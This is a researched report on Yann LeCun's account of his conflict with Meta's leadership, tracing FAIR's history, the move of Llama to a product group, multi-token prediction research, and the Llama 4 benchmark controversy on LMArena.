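# Yann LeCun's account of his clash with Mark Zuckerberg over research direction at Meta

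## Yann LeCun, his laboratory at Meta and the January 2026 interview

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who founded an artificial intelligence laboratory at Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and worked for the company until the end of 2025. That November he announced that he was leaving to start his own company. About six weeks later the Financial Times published an interview in which he criticized Meta's bet on language models, the release of its Llama 4 model and the inexperience of his new manager. Much of the press interpreted the interview as describing a falling-out with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive. Some of LeCun's remarks support that reading, but others concern different people, and by LeCun's account Zuckerberg liked the research LeCun was leaving to pursue.

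### People, organizations and terms

LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, traces his interest in AI to a book he read as an engineering student. It recorded a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that humans have an inbuilt capacity for language, and the psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought people learn most of it. LeCun decided that Chomsky could not be right. He told the story again in the 2026 interview, which took its headline from his conclusion that "intelligence really is about learning". Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) reproduced the passage.

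According to *The rise of Yann LeCun* (Smith, 2025), LeCun joined AT&T Bell Labs in 1988, where he developed convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from examples to recognize patterns in images. Banks used his system to read handwritten checks, and at one point it read 10% to 20% of all checks in the United States. He has taught at New York University (NYU) since 2003. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

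LeCun's laboratory at Meta, FAIR (originally Facebook AI Research, later Fundamental AI Research), does long-term research. In 2023 Meta created a separate, product-oriented group, GenAI, to develop its Llama models. In 2025 it formed Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), a division that took in all of its AI work, including FAIR. Alexandr Wang heads MSL. He had founded and run Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. Meta hired him in June 2025, when he was 28, as part of a $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI.

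The technical disagreement is about two kinds of AI model. One kind, the large language model (LLM), learns mainly by predicting the next piece of text. To write an answer, it estimates which word or fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats this with the longer text. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on an LLM, and Llama is Meta's family of LLMs.

A world model predicts how a situation will change, including in response to actions. A robot with a good one could predict what would happen if it pushed or lifted a cup, and then choose what to do. LeCun wants such systems to learn largely from video and other data about physical space, using his method JEPA, which predicts an abstract summary of a scene and leaves out most of its detail. He has called LLMs "useful" but argued that they will never reason and plan as humans do. In November 2025, the Financial Times'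 *Meta chief AI scientist Yann LeCun plans to exit* contrasted this position with Zuckerberg's strategy.

### The terms on which LeCun joined

Facebook first approached LeCun for advice on getting into deep learning, the branch of AI that uses neural networks with many layers, and it also called Bengio. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science soon after his appointment, LeCun said that Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, asked whether he would like to join. LeCun replied that he was happy at NYU and did not want to move, and he suggested other people. Zuckerberg then called him about creating a research laboratory, and LeCun told him, "I'm not leaving NYU and I'm not leaving New York." They later met in person in California. By then, LeCun said, it was clear that Zuckerberg wanted an advanced laboratory with very ambitious goals, and Facebook accepted both of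 his terms.

Records from the time show that LeCun kept his university post and did not move to California, two of the three conditions he now lists. In his announcement of 9 December 2013, reproduced in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence* (Drobnis, 2013), he also wrote that he would remain a part-time professor at NYU and go on teaching there. Facebook opened an office for the laboratory a short walk from the university.

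The evidence is weaker for the remaining condition, that the laboratory would make its results public. LeCun listed it in the 2026 interview, twelve years after the event, but did not bring it up with NYU or in the announcement. The website Neuron Makers lists the same condition, but it is a weak source and may only be repeating him. The condition does fit the period. Semafor's *AI 'godfather' LeCun slights Meta's superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) describes the previous decade as a time when companies gave leading academics immense resources and let them publish their discoveries immediately. LeCun probably asked for open publication, but it is less certain that he made it a formal term.

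The three conditions protected him as an academic but gave him no say in which research Meta would turn into products or who would manage him, the subjects of most of his later complaints. In the 2026 interview he described the early days at Facebook as a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche" and added that money was clearly not going to be a problem. A company can withdraw such generous treatment without breaking any promise.

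### From director to chief AI scientist

LeCun ran FAIR for about four years, then stepped down as director in January 2018 to become Facebook's chief AI scientist. Jérôme Pesenti, who had been chief executive of the start-up BenevolentTech and before that a technology chief at IBM, took over managing FAIR and the Applied Machine Learning group, which built AI into Facebook's products.

LeCun told Quartz that both groups had reported to Schroepfer, who no longer had time for them, and that the company needed one person to oversee AI from research through to product. LeCun helped search for that person. He was "quite happy" to hand over managing more than a hundred researchers and his duties as the company's public advocate for AI, and he kept control of FAIR's research direction. On paper, he now reported to Pesenti.

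When LeCun left Meta, he had not been in charge of the laboratory's staff or daily business for almost eight years, which matters for reading what he said in 2026. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, began directing Meta's AI research division in 2023, according to the Associated Press (2025). LeCun had also worked under a manager who was not a career academic before Wang. Smith reported that LeCun answered to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, immediately before the 2025 reorganization.

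In his farewell post, LeCun divided his twelve years at Meta into five as founding director and seven as chief AI scientist, and BBC's *Why an AI 'godfather' is quitting Meta after 12 years* quoted those figures. They are slightly off. He was director from December 2013 to January 2018, or four years and a month, which leaves nearly eight years as chief AI scientist. Channels TV's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Leaving For Startup* (2025) described him as leading FAIR for all twelve years.

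### Timeline

Accounts of the departure often confuse three dates in late 2025. On 11 November the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the conversations, reported that LeCun had told colleagues he planned to leave within the coming months and was in early talks to raise money. He had not yet said anything publicly. He confirmed the plan on 19 November in posts where he also thanked Zuckerberg. Sriram reported for Reuters that LeCun would leave at the end of the year and that Meta would be a partner of his new company. LeCun therefore remained on Meta's staff for about six weeks after the announcement, and the interview took place during that time.

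| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2013 | LeCun announces that he will direct a new AI laboratory at Facebook |
| 2015 | FAIR opens a laboratory in Paris |
| January 2018 | LeCun becomes chief AI scientist; Pesenti takes over the management of FAIR |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 2023 | Meta releases the first Llama model and creates the GenAI organization |
| April 2025 | Meta releases Llama 4 |
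| June 2025 | Meta invests in Scale AI and hires Wang, who becomes LeCun's manager |
| October 2025 | Meta cuts about 600 jobs in its AI division |
| 11 November 2025 | The Financial Times reports that LeCun plans to leave |
| 19 November 2025 | LeCun announces his departure |
| December 2025 | LeCun has lunch with the Financial Times in Paris |
| End of 2025 | LeCun's employment at Meta ends |
| 2 January 2026 | The Financial Times publishes the interview |

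### The interview as a source

Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at the Financial Times, met LeCun over lunch in Paris. The paper published her article as "LeCun: 'Intelligence really is about learning'", and the technology site Ars Technica republished it in full without requiring a subscription.

The interview is part of a long-running series conducted over meals. Like others in the series, it gives a lot of space to the food and drink, as readers commenting at Language Log noticed. One of them was pleased to learn that LeCun had played the crumhorn, a Renaissance wind instrument, in his youth. The quarrel at Meta is one of several subjects in the article. Heikkilä wrote it as a narrative that alternates between quotations from LeCun and her summaries of what he told her, so a reader who wants to know exactly what he alleged has to distinguish the two.

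LeCun still worked for Meta at the time and expected it to be a partner, which gave him a reason for restraint. But he was also raising money for a company founded on the idea that the rest of the industry had chosen the wrong method, and that company benefited if Meta's language-model work looked like a failure. He also expressed his low opinion of LLMs outside the lunch interview. On The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode published on 15 December, he called the idea of reaching superintelligence by training ever larger LLMs "complete bullshit". His statements about events inside Meta are harder to check, and for some of them he is the only named witness.

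The interview contains these grounds for leaving, or complaints that bear on it:

- Staying at Meta had become "politically difficult". The two words are LeCun's and the sentence around them is Heikkilä's. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* repeated them in the same form.
- The product teams passed over new ideas from research. This is direct quotation: they were "going for things that were essentially safe and proved", and "when you do this, you fall behind."
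- Zuckerberg pressed for faster development of AI. This is paraphrase.
- After Llama 4, Zuckerberg lost confidence in the people involved and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". This is direct quotation.
- The people Meta had recently hired were "completely LLM-pilled", a quoted phrase inside a paraphrase. In a longer direct quotation LeCun said that many people at Meta, "including perhaps Alex", would prefer him not to tell the world that LLMs are a dead end on the way to superintelligence.
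- Wang was "young" and "inexperienced". These are single quoted words, backed by a direct quotation in which LeCun said that Wang learns fast but has no experience of research. That Wang had become his manager is background supplied by the reporter, and Smith had reported it in November.
- Zuckerberg liked the work on world models, yet put the company's money into a new group devoted to LLMs. This is paraphrase too.

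The phrase "politically difficult" comes closest to a stated reason for LeCun's departure. Most of the other items are criticisms of Meta, and treating them as his motives is the reader's inference. The strongest direct quotation about Zuckerberg himself concerns the GenAI organization, which LeCun was not part of. The two items that would make Zuckerberg his opponent over research, the pressure for speed and the money for LLMs, are in the reporter's words.

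### Altered versions in the press

Most people learned of the interview through short articles, many of which changed what LeCun had said. In one widely repeated version, Zuckerberg tells LeCun to build an LLM for Meta after the success of ChatGPT, and LeCun agrees on condition that the model be open and free. Landymore's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit* and Windows Central's *Former Chief AI Scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang "young and inexperienced"* both give this version. The two articles are not independent, since both contain the phrase "ordered LeCun develop Meta's own LLM", with the same missing "to".

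In the interview, LeCun describes only insisting on open release, meaning that Meta should let outsiders download the trained model and modify it. He mentions no request from Zuckerberg to build it and no bargain. He could have insisted on open release without helping to build the model, and he has repeatedly played down his part in Llama. The Decoder noted his recent statement that he had had almost nothing to do with the LLM project since the original Llama. French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs*, describing a 2026 conversation with the podcast host Jacob Effron, put his technical influence on Llama at zero. This matters for the clash with Zuckerberg because, in the popular version, the two men made a deal over Llama that one of them could later be accused of betraying.

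Landymore also wrote that LeCun blamed the failure of Llama 4 on Zuckerberg putting pressure on "LeCun's unit". LeCun's unit was FAIR, but Llama 4 came from the GenAI organization. The error makes LeCun seem to be complaining about his own treatment, when he was complaining about how Zuckerberg treated another group at Meta.

Press coverage enlarged Wang's part in a similar way. Directly after describing how Zuckerberg had sidelined the GenAI organization, LeCun said that many people had left and more would follow. Small (2026), in *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'*, kept that order in the text, but according to the line under the headline, LeCun warned that Wang would set off a staff exodus. The Decoder printed LeCun's much-quoted remark about telling a researcher what to do but omitted the sentence before it, in which he denied that Wang was doing so.

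Some coverage also got dates wrong. Landymore and Windows Central both dated LeCun's "abrupt exit" to November, when he had only announced that he would leave. *Meta's 29-Year-Old AI Chief Faces Criticism, LeCun Warns of Potential Talent Exodus*, an article on the investment site Rallies, placed the remarks about Wang at a conference in Paris on 22 May 2024, more than a year before Meta hired Wang.

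## How language models moved from research to a product group, 2023 to early 2025

FAIR was already building language models when ChatGPT appeared, and one of them had just embarrassed Meta. *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (Goldman, 2024) describes how FAIR put Galactica, an LLM for scientific texts, online in November 2022. Galactica cited research papers that did not exist and listed the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta's researchers shut it down after three days of criticism. OpenAI released ChatGPT twelve days later, and FAIR spent the winter working on the first Llama.

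### The first Llama and the GenAI organization

The New York Times (2023) reported that LeCun's scientists in Paris had a model called Genesis nearly ready early that year and wanted to release it as open source, but that Meta's legal and policy teams objected. Genesis was probably the first Llama, given the place and date. Meta restricted the release, requiring researchers to apply for access and barring commercial use. When someone on X asked why, LeCun replied that the last time Meta had offered an LLM to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face". The full model leaked online within weeks.

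Llama came out on Friday, 24 February 2023. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) reported that the following Monday Zuckerberg announced a "new top-level product group" to "turbocharge" Meta's work on generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple, led the group and reported to Chris Cox. Researchers doing longer-term work stayed outside it. The group drew staff from across the company, including FAIR, and received more than 2,000 internal applications, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*. Al-Dahle told Goldman that his job was to develop state-of-the-art models and "put them in product at record speed", so speed was part of the GenAI group's purpose from the start, two years before Llama 4.

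Accounts differ on who built Llama 2. In a post on X in late November 2025, LeCun credited GenAI with Llama 2, 3 and 4. Goldman (2025), in *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say*, credited FAIR with the first two Llama models and wrote that a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri, a Meta vice-president, took over afterwards. Both accounts may be roughly right, because people moved between the groups. Maginative's *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, which summarizes an investigation by The Information, reports that Meta scrapped a competing language model called OPT and had members of the OPT and Llama teams work together on Llama 2. By Llama 3, in 2024, the work clearly belonged to the product side.

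### The decision to release Llama 2 openly

The leak of the first Llama showed Meta's leaders how many developers wanted such a model. LeCun recalled people writing in to say it could create an entire industry. The leaders argued in weekly calls about whether to release the next version openly. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, then head of FAIR, thought an open release would improve Llama faster and at lower cost. Other executives worried customers would never pay for something they had been getting for free, and that Meta could face legal trouble if someone used the model for hacking.

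Zuckerberg made the decision after consulting people on every side, according to Al-Dahle. LeCun remembered him ending the argument with "Okay, we're just going to do it." On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for research and commercial use. It published the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) but kept the training data secret and restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

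LeCun has told this story consistently, though the allies he names vary. At the VivaTech conference in 2026, he named Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, as the other strong advocate of release, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*. The shortest version is in the lunch interview, reprinted by Ars Technica as *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, where Heikkilä wrote only that LeCun "insisted" on open release. That leaves out the debate and makes the outcome sound more like his doing. In the fuller accounts, he was one of several people who persuaded Zuckerberg. Zuckerberg therefore agreed with LeCun on the one major Llama decision in which LeCun clearly took part.

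### The original authors leave

Fourteen people signed the paper that introduced the first Llama. By May 2025 eleven of them had left Meta, according to Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent*, which took the dates from their LinkedIn profiles:

| Period | Authors who left |
|---|---|
| January to March 2023 | Guillaume Lample, Edouard Grave, Gautier Izacard |
| May and June 2023 | Armand Joulin, Timothée Lacroix, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Thibaut Lavril |
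| November 2023 | Eric Hambro |
| July and August 2024 | Aurélien Rodriguez, Baptiste Rozière |
| February 2025 | Naman Goyal |

Lample and Lacroix co-founded Mistral AI, a Paris start-up that competes with Meta in open models, and Lachaux and Rozière also joined the company. The eleven had spent an average of more than five years at Meta.

Half of the original Llama paper's authors had left before Meta released Llama 2. The GenAI organization was only a few months old by then, so its later caution cannot explain those departures. The Information attributed them to a fight over computing power. The departures meant that GenAI developed Llama 3 and 4 without most of the people who had designed the original Llama, which may have made it harder for research ideas to reach the product group.

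### The "safe and proved" charge

LeCun's complaint that the product teams kept to what was "safe and proved" is about a later period. Heikkilä, paraphrasing him, wrote that communication broke down because Zuckerberg pressed GenAI to move faster. "We had a lot of new ideas and really cool stuff", LeCun said.

Pressure for speed could make a product group cautious. A new training method needs experiments before anyone can trust it in a large model, and a failed experiment wastes weeks. A manager with a fixed release date will tend to use what worked last time, and nobody then has time for researchers' proposals.

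In LeCun's account, Zuckerberg pressured GenAI. LeCun did not say that Zuckerberg hurried him, changed his projects or told FAIR what to study. Product managers and engineers turned down the ideas, and Zuckerberg's role was indirect. The "we" probably means FAIR as a whole, since LeCun's own research was on world models and the product group was building LLMs.

The timing is unclear. In an article published on 2 January 2026, Heikkilä wrote that Meta "switched gears aggressively" on AI "last year", which should mean 2025. But she places the pressure before the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, which would leave only about three months. She may have written this in December and meant 2024. That fits the rest of the story better, because FAIR published several ideas for improving language models in 2024.

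In April 2025, days after the Llama 4 release, LeCun had described the split between the groups more favourably, telling Goldman that a separate product group let FAIR concentrate on long-term research. Meta said in the same article that FAIR and GenAI "work closely together" and that this sped up decisions. LeCun was still a Meta executive speaking for the company, so his later criticism may be more candid, but he did not mention a breakdown at the time.

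### Multi-token prediction as a test case

LeCun did not name the ideas that GenAI passed over, but several that FAIR published in 2024 are plausible candidates. The Byte Latent Transformer reads raw bytes of text in groups of varying length, where an ordinary LLM uses a fixed vocabulary of word fragments. Coconut lets a model reason through intermediate steps in its internal numerical representations without writing them out as words. Large Concept Models predict a representation of the next sentence instead of the next word fragment.

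FAIR published those three in December 2024. Goldman had reported on 19 November that Llama 4 models were already in training. Even if GenAI's engineers had heard about the work before publication, it was late to rebuild Llama 4 around any of the three.

The fourth idea, multi-token prediction, came out in April 2024 and makes a better test. Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024), in *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, proposed a small change to the way an LLM learns. In ordinary training an LLM predicts only the next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the training program adjusts it to make the token that really came next more probable. With multi-token prediction, training works like this:

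1. The main body of the network, or trunk, reads the text so far and produces one internal representation of it.
2. Several small output heads work from that representation in parallel. The first predicts the next token, the second predicts the one after that, and so on. After "The cat sat", four heads would have to predict "on", "the", "kitchen" and "floor".
3. The program measures the error of each head and adds the errors together. The total corrects the heads and the trunk.
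4. After training, engineers can discard the extra heads and use the model as an ordinary LLM. Or they can keep the heads to guess several tokens ahead, let the model check the guesses, and produce text faster.

With *n* heads, the total error over a text is

$$L_n = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_{t+i} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$$

where *x* with a subscript is the token at that position. Setting *n* to 1 gives ordinary training. The reason to expect an improvement is that many next tokens are easy to guess from the last few words, so a model can score well without representing where the text is going. Predicting four tokens ahead makes that harder.

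Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on computer code. To keep the comparison fair, they removed a layer from the trunk for every layer they added in the extra heads. Their 13-billion-parameter model solved 12% more problems than an ordinary model of the same size on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 17% more on MBPP, another benchmark. A 7-billion-parameter model with four heads could write code three times as fast.

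The gains depended on the amount of training. These are the shares of problems that the 7-billion-parameter models solved at the first attempt:

| Training data | Tokens predicted at once | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion tokens | 1 | 30.0% | 22.8% |
| 200 billion tokens | 4 | 33.8% | 24.0% |
| 1 trillion tokens, in four passes | 1 | 40.7% | 31.7% |
| 1 trillion tokens, in four passes | 4 | 43.1% | 31.6% |

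The method made the smallest models worse. On ordinary language, it did not improve scores on multiple-choice tests, and predicting four tokens lowered them slightly. On school mathematics problems, predicting two tokens improved results after 200 billion training tokens but worsened them after 500 billion.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used multi-token prediction within eight months. Its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists the technique among the model's main features and reports that it improved overall benchmark performance.

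DeepSeek's engineers adapted FAIR's design by replacing the parallel heads with a chain of modules (*DeepSeek*, 2025). Each module receives the output of the one before it and, during training, the correct preceding token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) credits the general method to the FAIR paper and notes that the chain takes extra training time, which DeepSeek's own comparison did not address. The developers of the Chinese model families MiMo, GLM, LongCat and Qwen3-Next later adopted DeepSeek's version, according to *Self-Distillation for Multi-Token Prediction* (2026).

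There is no public evidence on whether Llama 4 used multi-token prediction. The released model's design doesn't show whether it did, because Meta could have trained it with extra heads and then removed them.

This supports a modest form of LeCun's charge. FAIR had at least one good idea for improving LLMs, and a competitor made it work in a very large model before Meta released Llama 4. Because Meta had a policy of publishing research, DeepSeek could read about the method as soon as anyone else outside FAIR. But the example does not show that GenAI rejected the idea, let alone that it did so under pressure from Zuckerberg. GenAI may have tried it and found no benefit. The example was also picked with hindsight, since it is the only one of the four that other companies are known to have adopted widely.

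### Reasons to prefer tested methods

An engineer reading the FAIR paper in spring 2024 had reason to be cautious, because research ideas often look good in small experiments and fail in large models, where mistakes cost far more. The largest model in the paper had 13 billion parameters, and Meta was about to release a Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion. Some of the benefits shrank or disappeared with more training data, and Llama had to answer general questions as well as write code. DeepSeek's success has since removed much of the reason for doubt, but nobody at Meta could have known that in advance.

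Meta's previous models also did well without much novelty. Joe Spisak, who led product management for generative AI, stressed execution and scale, along with continued innovation, in Sequoia Capital's *Meta’s Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B*. Goldman reports that the largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks, so Heikkilä's remark that the models after Llama 2 were "duds" is wrong about Llama 3. LeCun's rule that a company falls behind when it sticks to proven methods also needs qualifying, since GenAI was still gaining on competitors in July 2024. His criticism is more convincing after that, when competitors were changing their methods.

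Some outsiders thought that Meta had given its researchers too much freedom. *Where Is Meta's Generative Play?*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI on a June 2023 Wall Street Journal investigation, pointed out that OpenAI had made its breakthrough with a focused team of hundreds, and judged that structure more promising for a business even though it drives some researchers away. Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer, told Goldman that industrial laboratories should work closely with product teams so that each learns from the other. Meijer was defending the product focus, but LeCun said that this kind of collaboration had broken down at Meta.

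### LeCun's part in Llama

In his November 2025 post, LeCun wrote that he had done no technical work on any version of Llama. He said that a small FAIR team in Paris built the first and that his contribution was to push for the open release of Llama 2. Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta’s Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role* (2025) paraphrases the post, but it is an article for cryptocurrency traders and a poor source for anything else. His statement in The Decoder covered only the time after the original Llama, so it does not rule out some part in the first model. Either way, he did not help design or train Llama 3 or 4.

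LeCun may have had more influence than this suggests, though not a helpful kind. Insiders speaking anonymously told the Wall Street Journal in 2023 that LLM researchers at Meta struggled to get computing and engineering support because LeCun was unenthusiastic about the technology. He had not managed FAIR since 2018, so he can hardly have controlled its budget alone. But if the insiders were right, part of the distance between LeCun and the Llama developers predated the GenAI organization, and some of it was his own doing.

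LeCun can speak directly about the argument over Llama 2 because he took part in it, and Al-Dahle confirmed that Zuckerberg consulted widely before deciding. LeCun was also well placed to know what FAIR had to offer. From January 2024 he, Pineau and Al-Dahle all reported to Cox, so he could have heard firsthand how the product side received FAIR's proposals. He is a weaker witness to why GenAI's engineers chose one training method over another, because he was not doing that work and already believed that LLMs were the wrong route to human-level intelligence.

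## Llama 4 and Zuckerberg's loss of confidence, April 2025

Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, on Saturday, 5 April 2025. The Information had reported the day before that technical snags had held them up, and soon afterwards it wrote that Meta might have rushed the release. Both models have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Meta, in *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gave these sizes and previewed a third, much larger model:

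| Model | Parameters active for each token | Total parameters | Status in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 17 billion | 109 billion | Released |
| Maverick | 17 billion | 400 billion | Released |
| Behemoth | 288 billion | Nearly 2 trillion | Still in training |

Meta claimed that Maverick beat OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on a broad range of benchmarks, and that Scout could take in 10 million tokens of text at once. Users soon complained of uneven quality. Independent tests collected by The Decoder (2025) showed promising results on standard benchmarks but weak results on long texts.

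Heikkilä called Llama 4 a "flop", which fairly describes its reception but is harsh on the model. The research group Epoch AI, in *Llama 4 Maverick*, ranked the released Maverick 15th of the 101 models it was tracking. It scored 132, compared with 128 for a model Meta had released in July 2024. That is a small gain for nine months' work, and far less than people expected after Maverick's first ranking on the website LMArena.

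### The two versions of Maverick

LMArena runs a leaderboard called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. LMArena converts the votes into a rating for each model with the Bradley-Terry method, which also takes account of how strong the opponents were. On the scale it uses, the predicted chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

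where *R* is a model's rating. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points only 52%.

Meta's announcement gave Maverick a rating of 1417. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that this put it in second place, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. He then added a correction that the second-place model was not the one Meta had released. Meta had credited the score to an "experimental chat version". Its fine print described that version as "optimized for conversationality", according to *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*.

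LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests to show what voters had preferred. The experimental model wrote longer answers with more formatting and many emoticons. The Decoder reported that the released Maverick came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the model to please voters, and LMArena changed its rules. Despite its headline, heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized models and that Meta had entered this one under a name ending in "Experimental". So Meta did disclose the substitution, but most people who saw the ranking would have assumed they could download the model that earned it.

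### What LeCun confirmed

Nine months later, LeCun told Heikkilä that the "results were fudged a little bit". In the same sentence, she paraphrased him as saying that the team used different models for different benchmarks to get better results. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* put her paraphrase in quotation marks as if the words were LeCun's. Fast Company's *Yann LeCun* added that the team had done this with versions of both Scout and Maverick, a detail that is not in the interview.

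The paraphrase may contain nothing new. Meta had credited only the LMArena rating to the experimental Maverick, which implied that the released models had produced the other scores and that Meta had therefore used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun may have meant only this, or that the team also picked versions for its mathematics and coding tests, which would be more serious. Heikkilä did not report asking a follow-up question.

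A worse accusation came from an anonymous post, which FastML quoted in translation. The writer alleged that Meta's leaders had suggested mixing benchmark questions into post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. A model trained this way can score well by recalling answers. The writer claimed to have resigned in protest and to have heard that Meta's vice-president of AI had done the same. FastML said it did not know whether the post was true but noted that Joelle Pineau had indeed resigned. Her resignation is weak support for the allegation, since she ran FAIR and was not in charge of Llama 4.

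The rumour that Meta had trained on test sets spread on X and Reddit, according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, wrote in a statement printed by VentureBeat, "that's simply not true and we would never do that." He blamed the uneven quality on the services running the models, which needed several days to get their software right because Meta had released the models as soon as they were ready. Faulty software could explain why one model behaved differently on two services, but not the gap on LMArena, where Meta had supplied a different model.

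| Accusation | Meta in April 2025 | LeCun in the interview |
|---|---|---|
| The Maverick ranked on LMArena was not the released one | Acknowledged | Confirmed, in general terms |
| Meta also chose versions to suit other benchmarks | Not addressed by Al-Dahle | Possibly confirmed; the wording is unclear |
| Meta trained on test sets | Denied | Not mentioned |
| The released models performed badly | Blamed on early software problems | Not mentioned |

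LeCun therefore did not contradict Al-Dahle's denial, though some coverage presented their statements as conflicting. Fast Company wrote that Al-Dahle had denied benchmarking different models from the ones Meta released. In the statement VentureBeat printed, he denied only the accusation of training on test sets.

### Why the best of several versions misleads

Suppose a team trains three versions of a model and gives each the same three tests. These scores are invented:

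| Version | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 60 | 64 | 68 |
| B | 66 | 78 | 63 | 69 |
| C | 61 | 67 | 82 | 70 |
| Best score on each test | 80 | 78 | 82 | 80 |

If the team reports the bottom row, it advertises a model that averages 80, though no such model exists. Each number in the advertisement is accurate, but someone who downloads version C gets the advertised conversation score and only 61 in mathematics.

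Luck can inflate scores even when all the versions are identical. Suppose a model's true rating is 1060, and luck in the voting moves each measurement up or down by 10 points with equal probability. A team that submits one copy will get 1060 on average. A team that submits two and keeps the better result will get 1070 three times out of four and 1050 the other time, for an average of 1065. With ten copies, it is almost certain to get 1070.

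Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tried this on the real site in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They submitted two identical copies of a small model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097. They also counted the models that companies were testing privately on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025. Meta had the most, with 27, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. Google was next with 10.

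Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which competes with Meta, and LMArena disputed much of what they wrote. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, an advantage that disappears as new people vote. The paper's simulation had produced much larger gains, but a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that these depended entirely on the assumed amount of random variation.

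LMArena has the better argument about the size of the effect. The paper's estimates are inconsistent, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. But new votes only remove luck from a score, and they don't help a reader when the ranked model is not the one released, which was the problem with Maverick. LMArena also said that its policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models, and the experimental Maverick was not publicly available. Willison objected more broadly that a company that can test dozens of versions and publish only the best has a strong incentive to game the ranking.

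Singh and colleagues could count Meta's private versions but not see their scores, so they could not tell whether the experimental Maverick was the best of the 27. Luck was probably a minor factor anyway, because a 38-point gap in their own experiment covered only nine models, while Maverick fell 30 places. Most of the drop must have come from the customization.

### Zuckerberg in public and in private

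After the remark about fudged results, LeCun told Heikkilä that Zuckerberg was "really upset" and had lost confidence in everyone involved. This is the part of LeCun's Llama 4 account that bears on the clash, and the part that most needs support from other sources.

Zuckerberg showed no sign of anger in public. On 29 April, in an interview with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Mark Zuckerberg*, he said he was "pretty happy with the first set of Llama 4 releases". When Patel pointed out that Maverick was by then 35th on Chatbot Arena, Zuckerberg answered that it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be near the top, and that the released version had not been tuned that way. He said many benchmarks were easy to game and that optimizing too hard for them had led Meta astray. He did not sound like someone who had just discovered a deception, though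 a chief executive would be unlikely to criticize his own staff on a podcast.

Reports from inside the company were very different. In mid-May the Wall Street Journal reported that senior executives were frustrated with the Llama 4 team and blamed it for the lack of progress on Behemoth (*Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model*, 2025, as distributed by Dow Jones). Meta had planned to release Behemoth in April, then postponed it to June, and then to autumn or later. It was also considering "significant management changes" in its AI product group. The Journal's sources did not name Zuckerberg as one of the frustrated executives. Fortune (2025) repeated the Journal's report, so it is not independent confirmation.

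In June, Bloomberg reported that Zuckerberg was dissatisfied with Llama 4 and the delays to Behemoth, according to The Decoder's *Zuckerberg forms elite AI team to catch up with competitors*. He was recruiting about 50 people for a new group, interviewing most of them himself at his homes, and had rearranged the offices so they would sit near him. RetailWire's *Mark Zuckerberg, ‘Frustrated’ by Llama 4, Assembles Meta ‘Superintelligence’ Team* (2025) attributes similar claims to Bloomberg and The New York Times, via CNN. The reports relied on anonymous sources, but they appeared more than six months before LeCun's interview, so they cannot have originated with his account.

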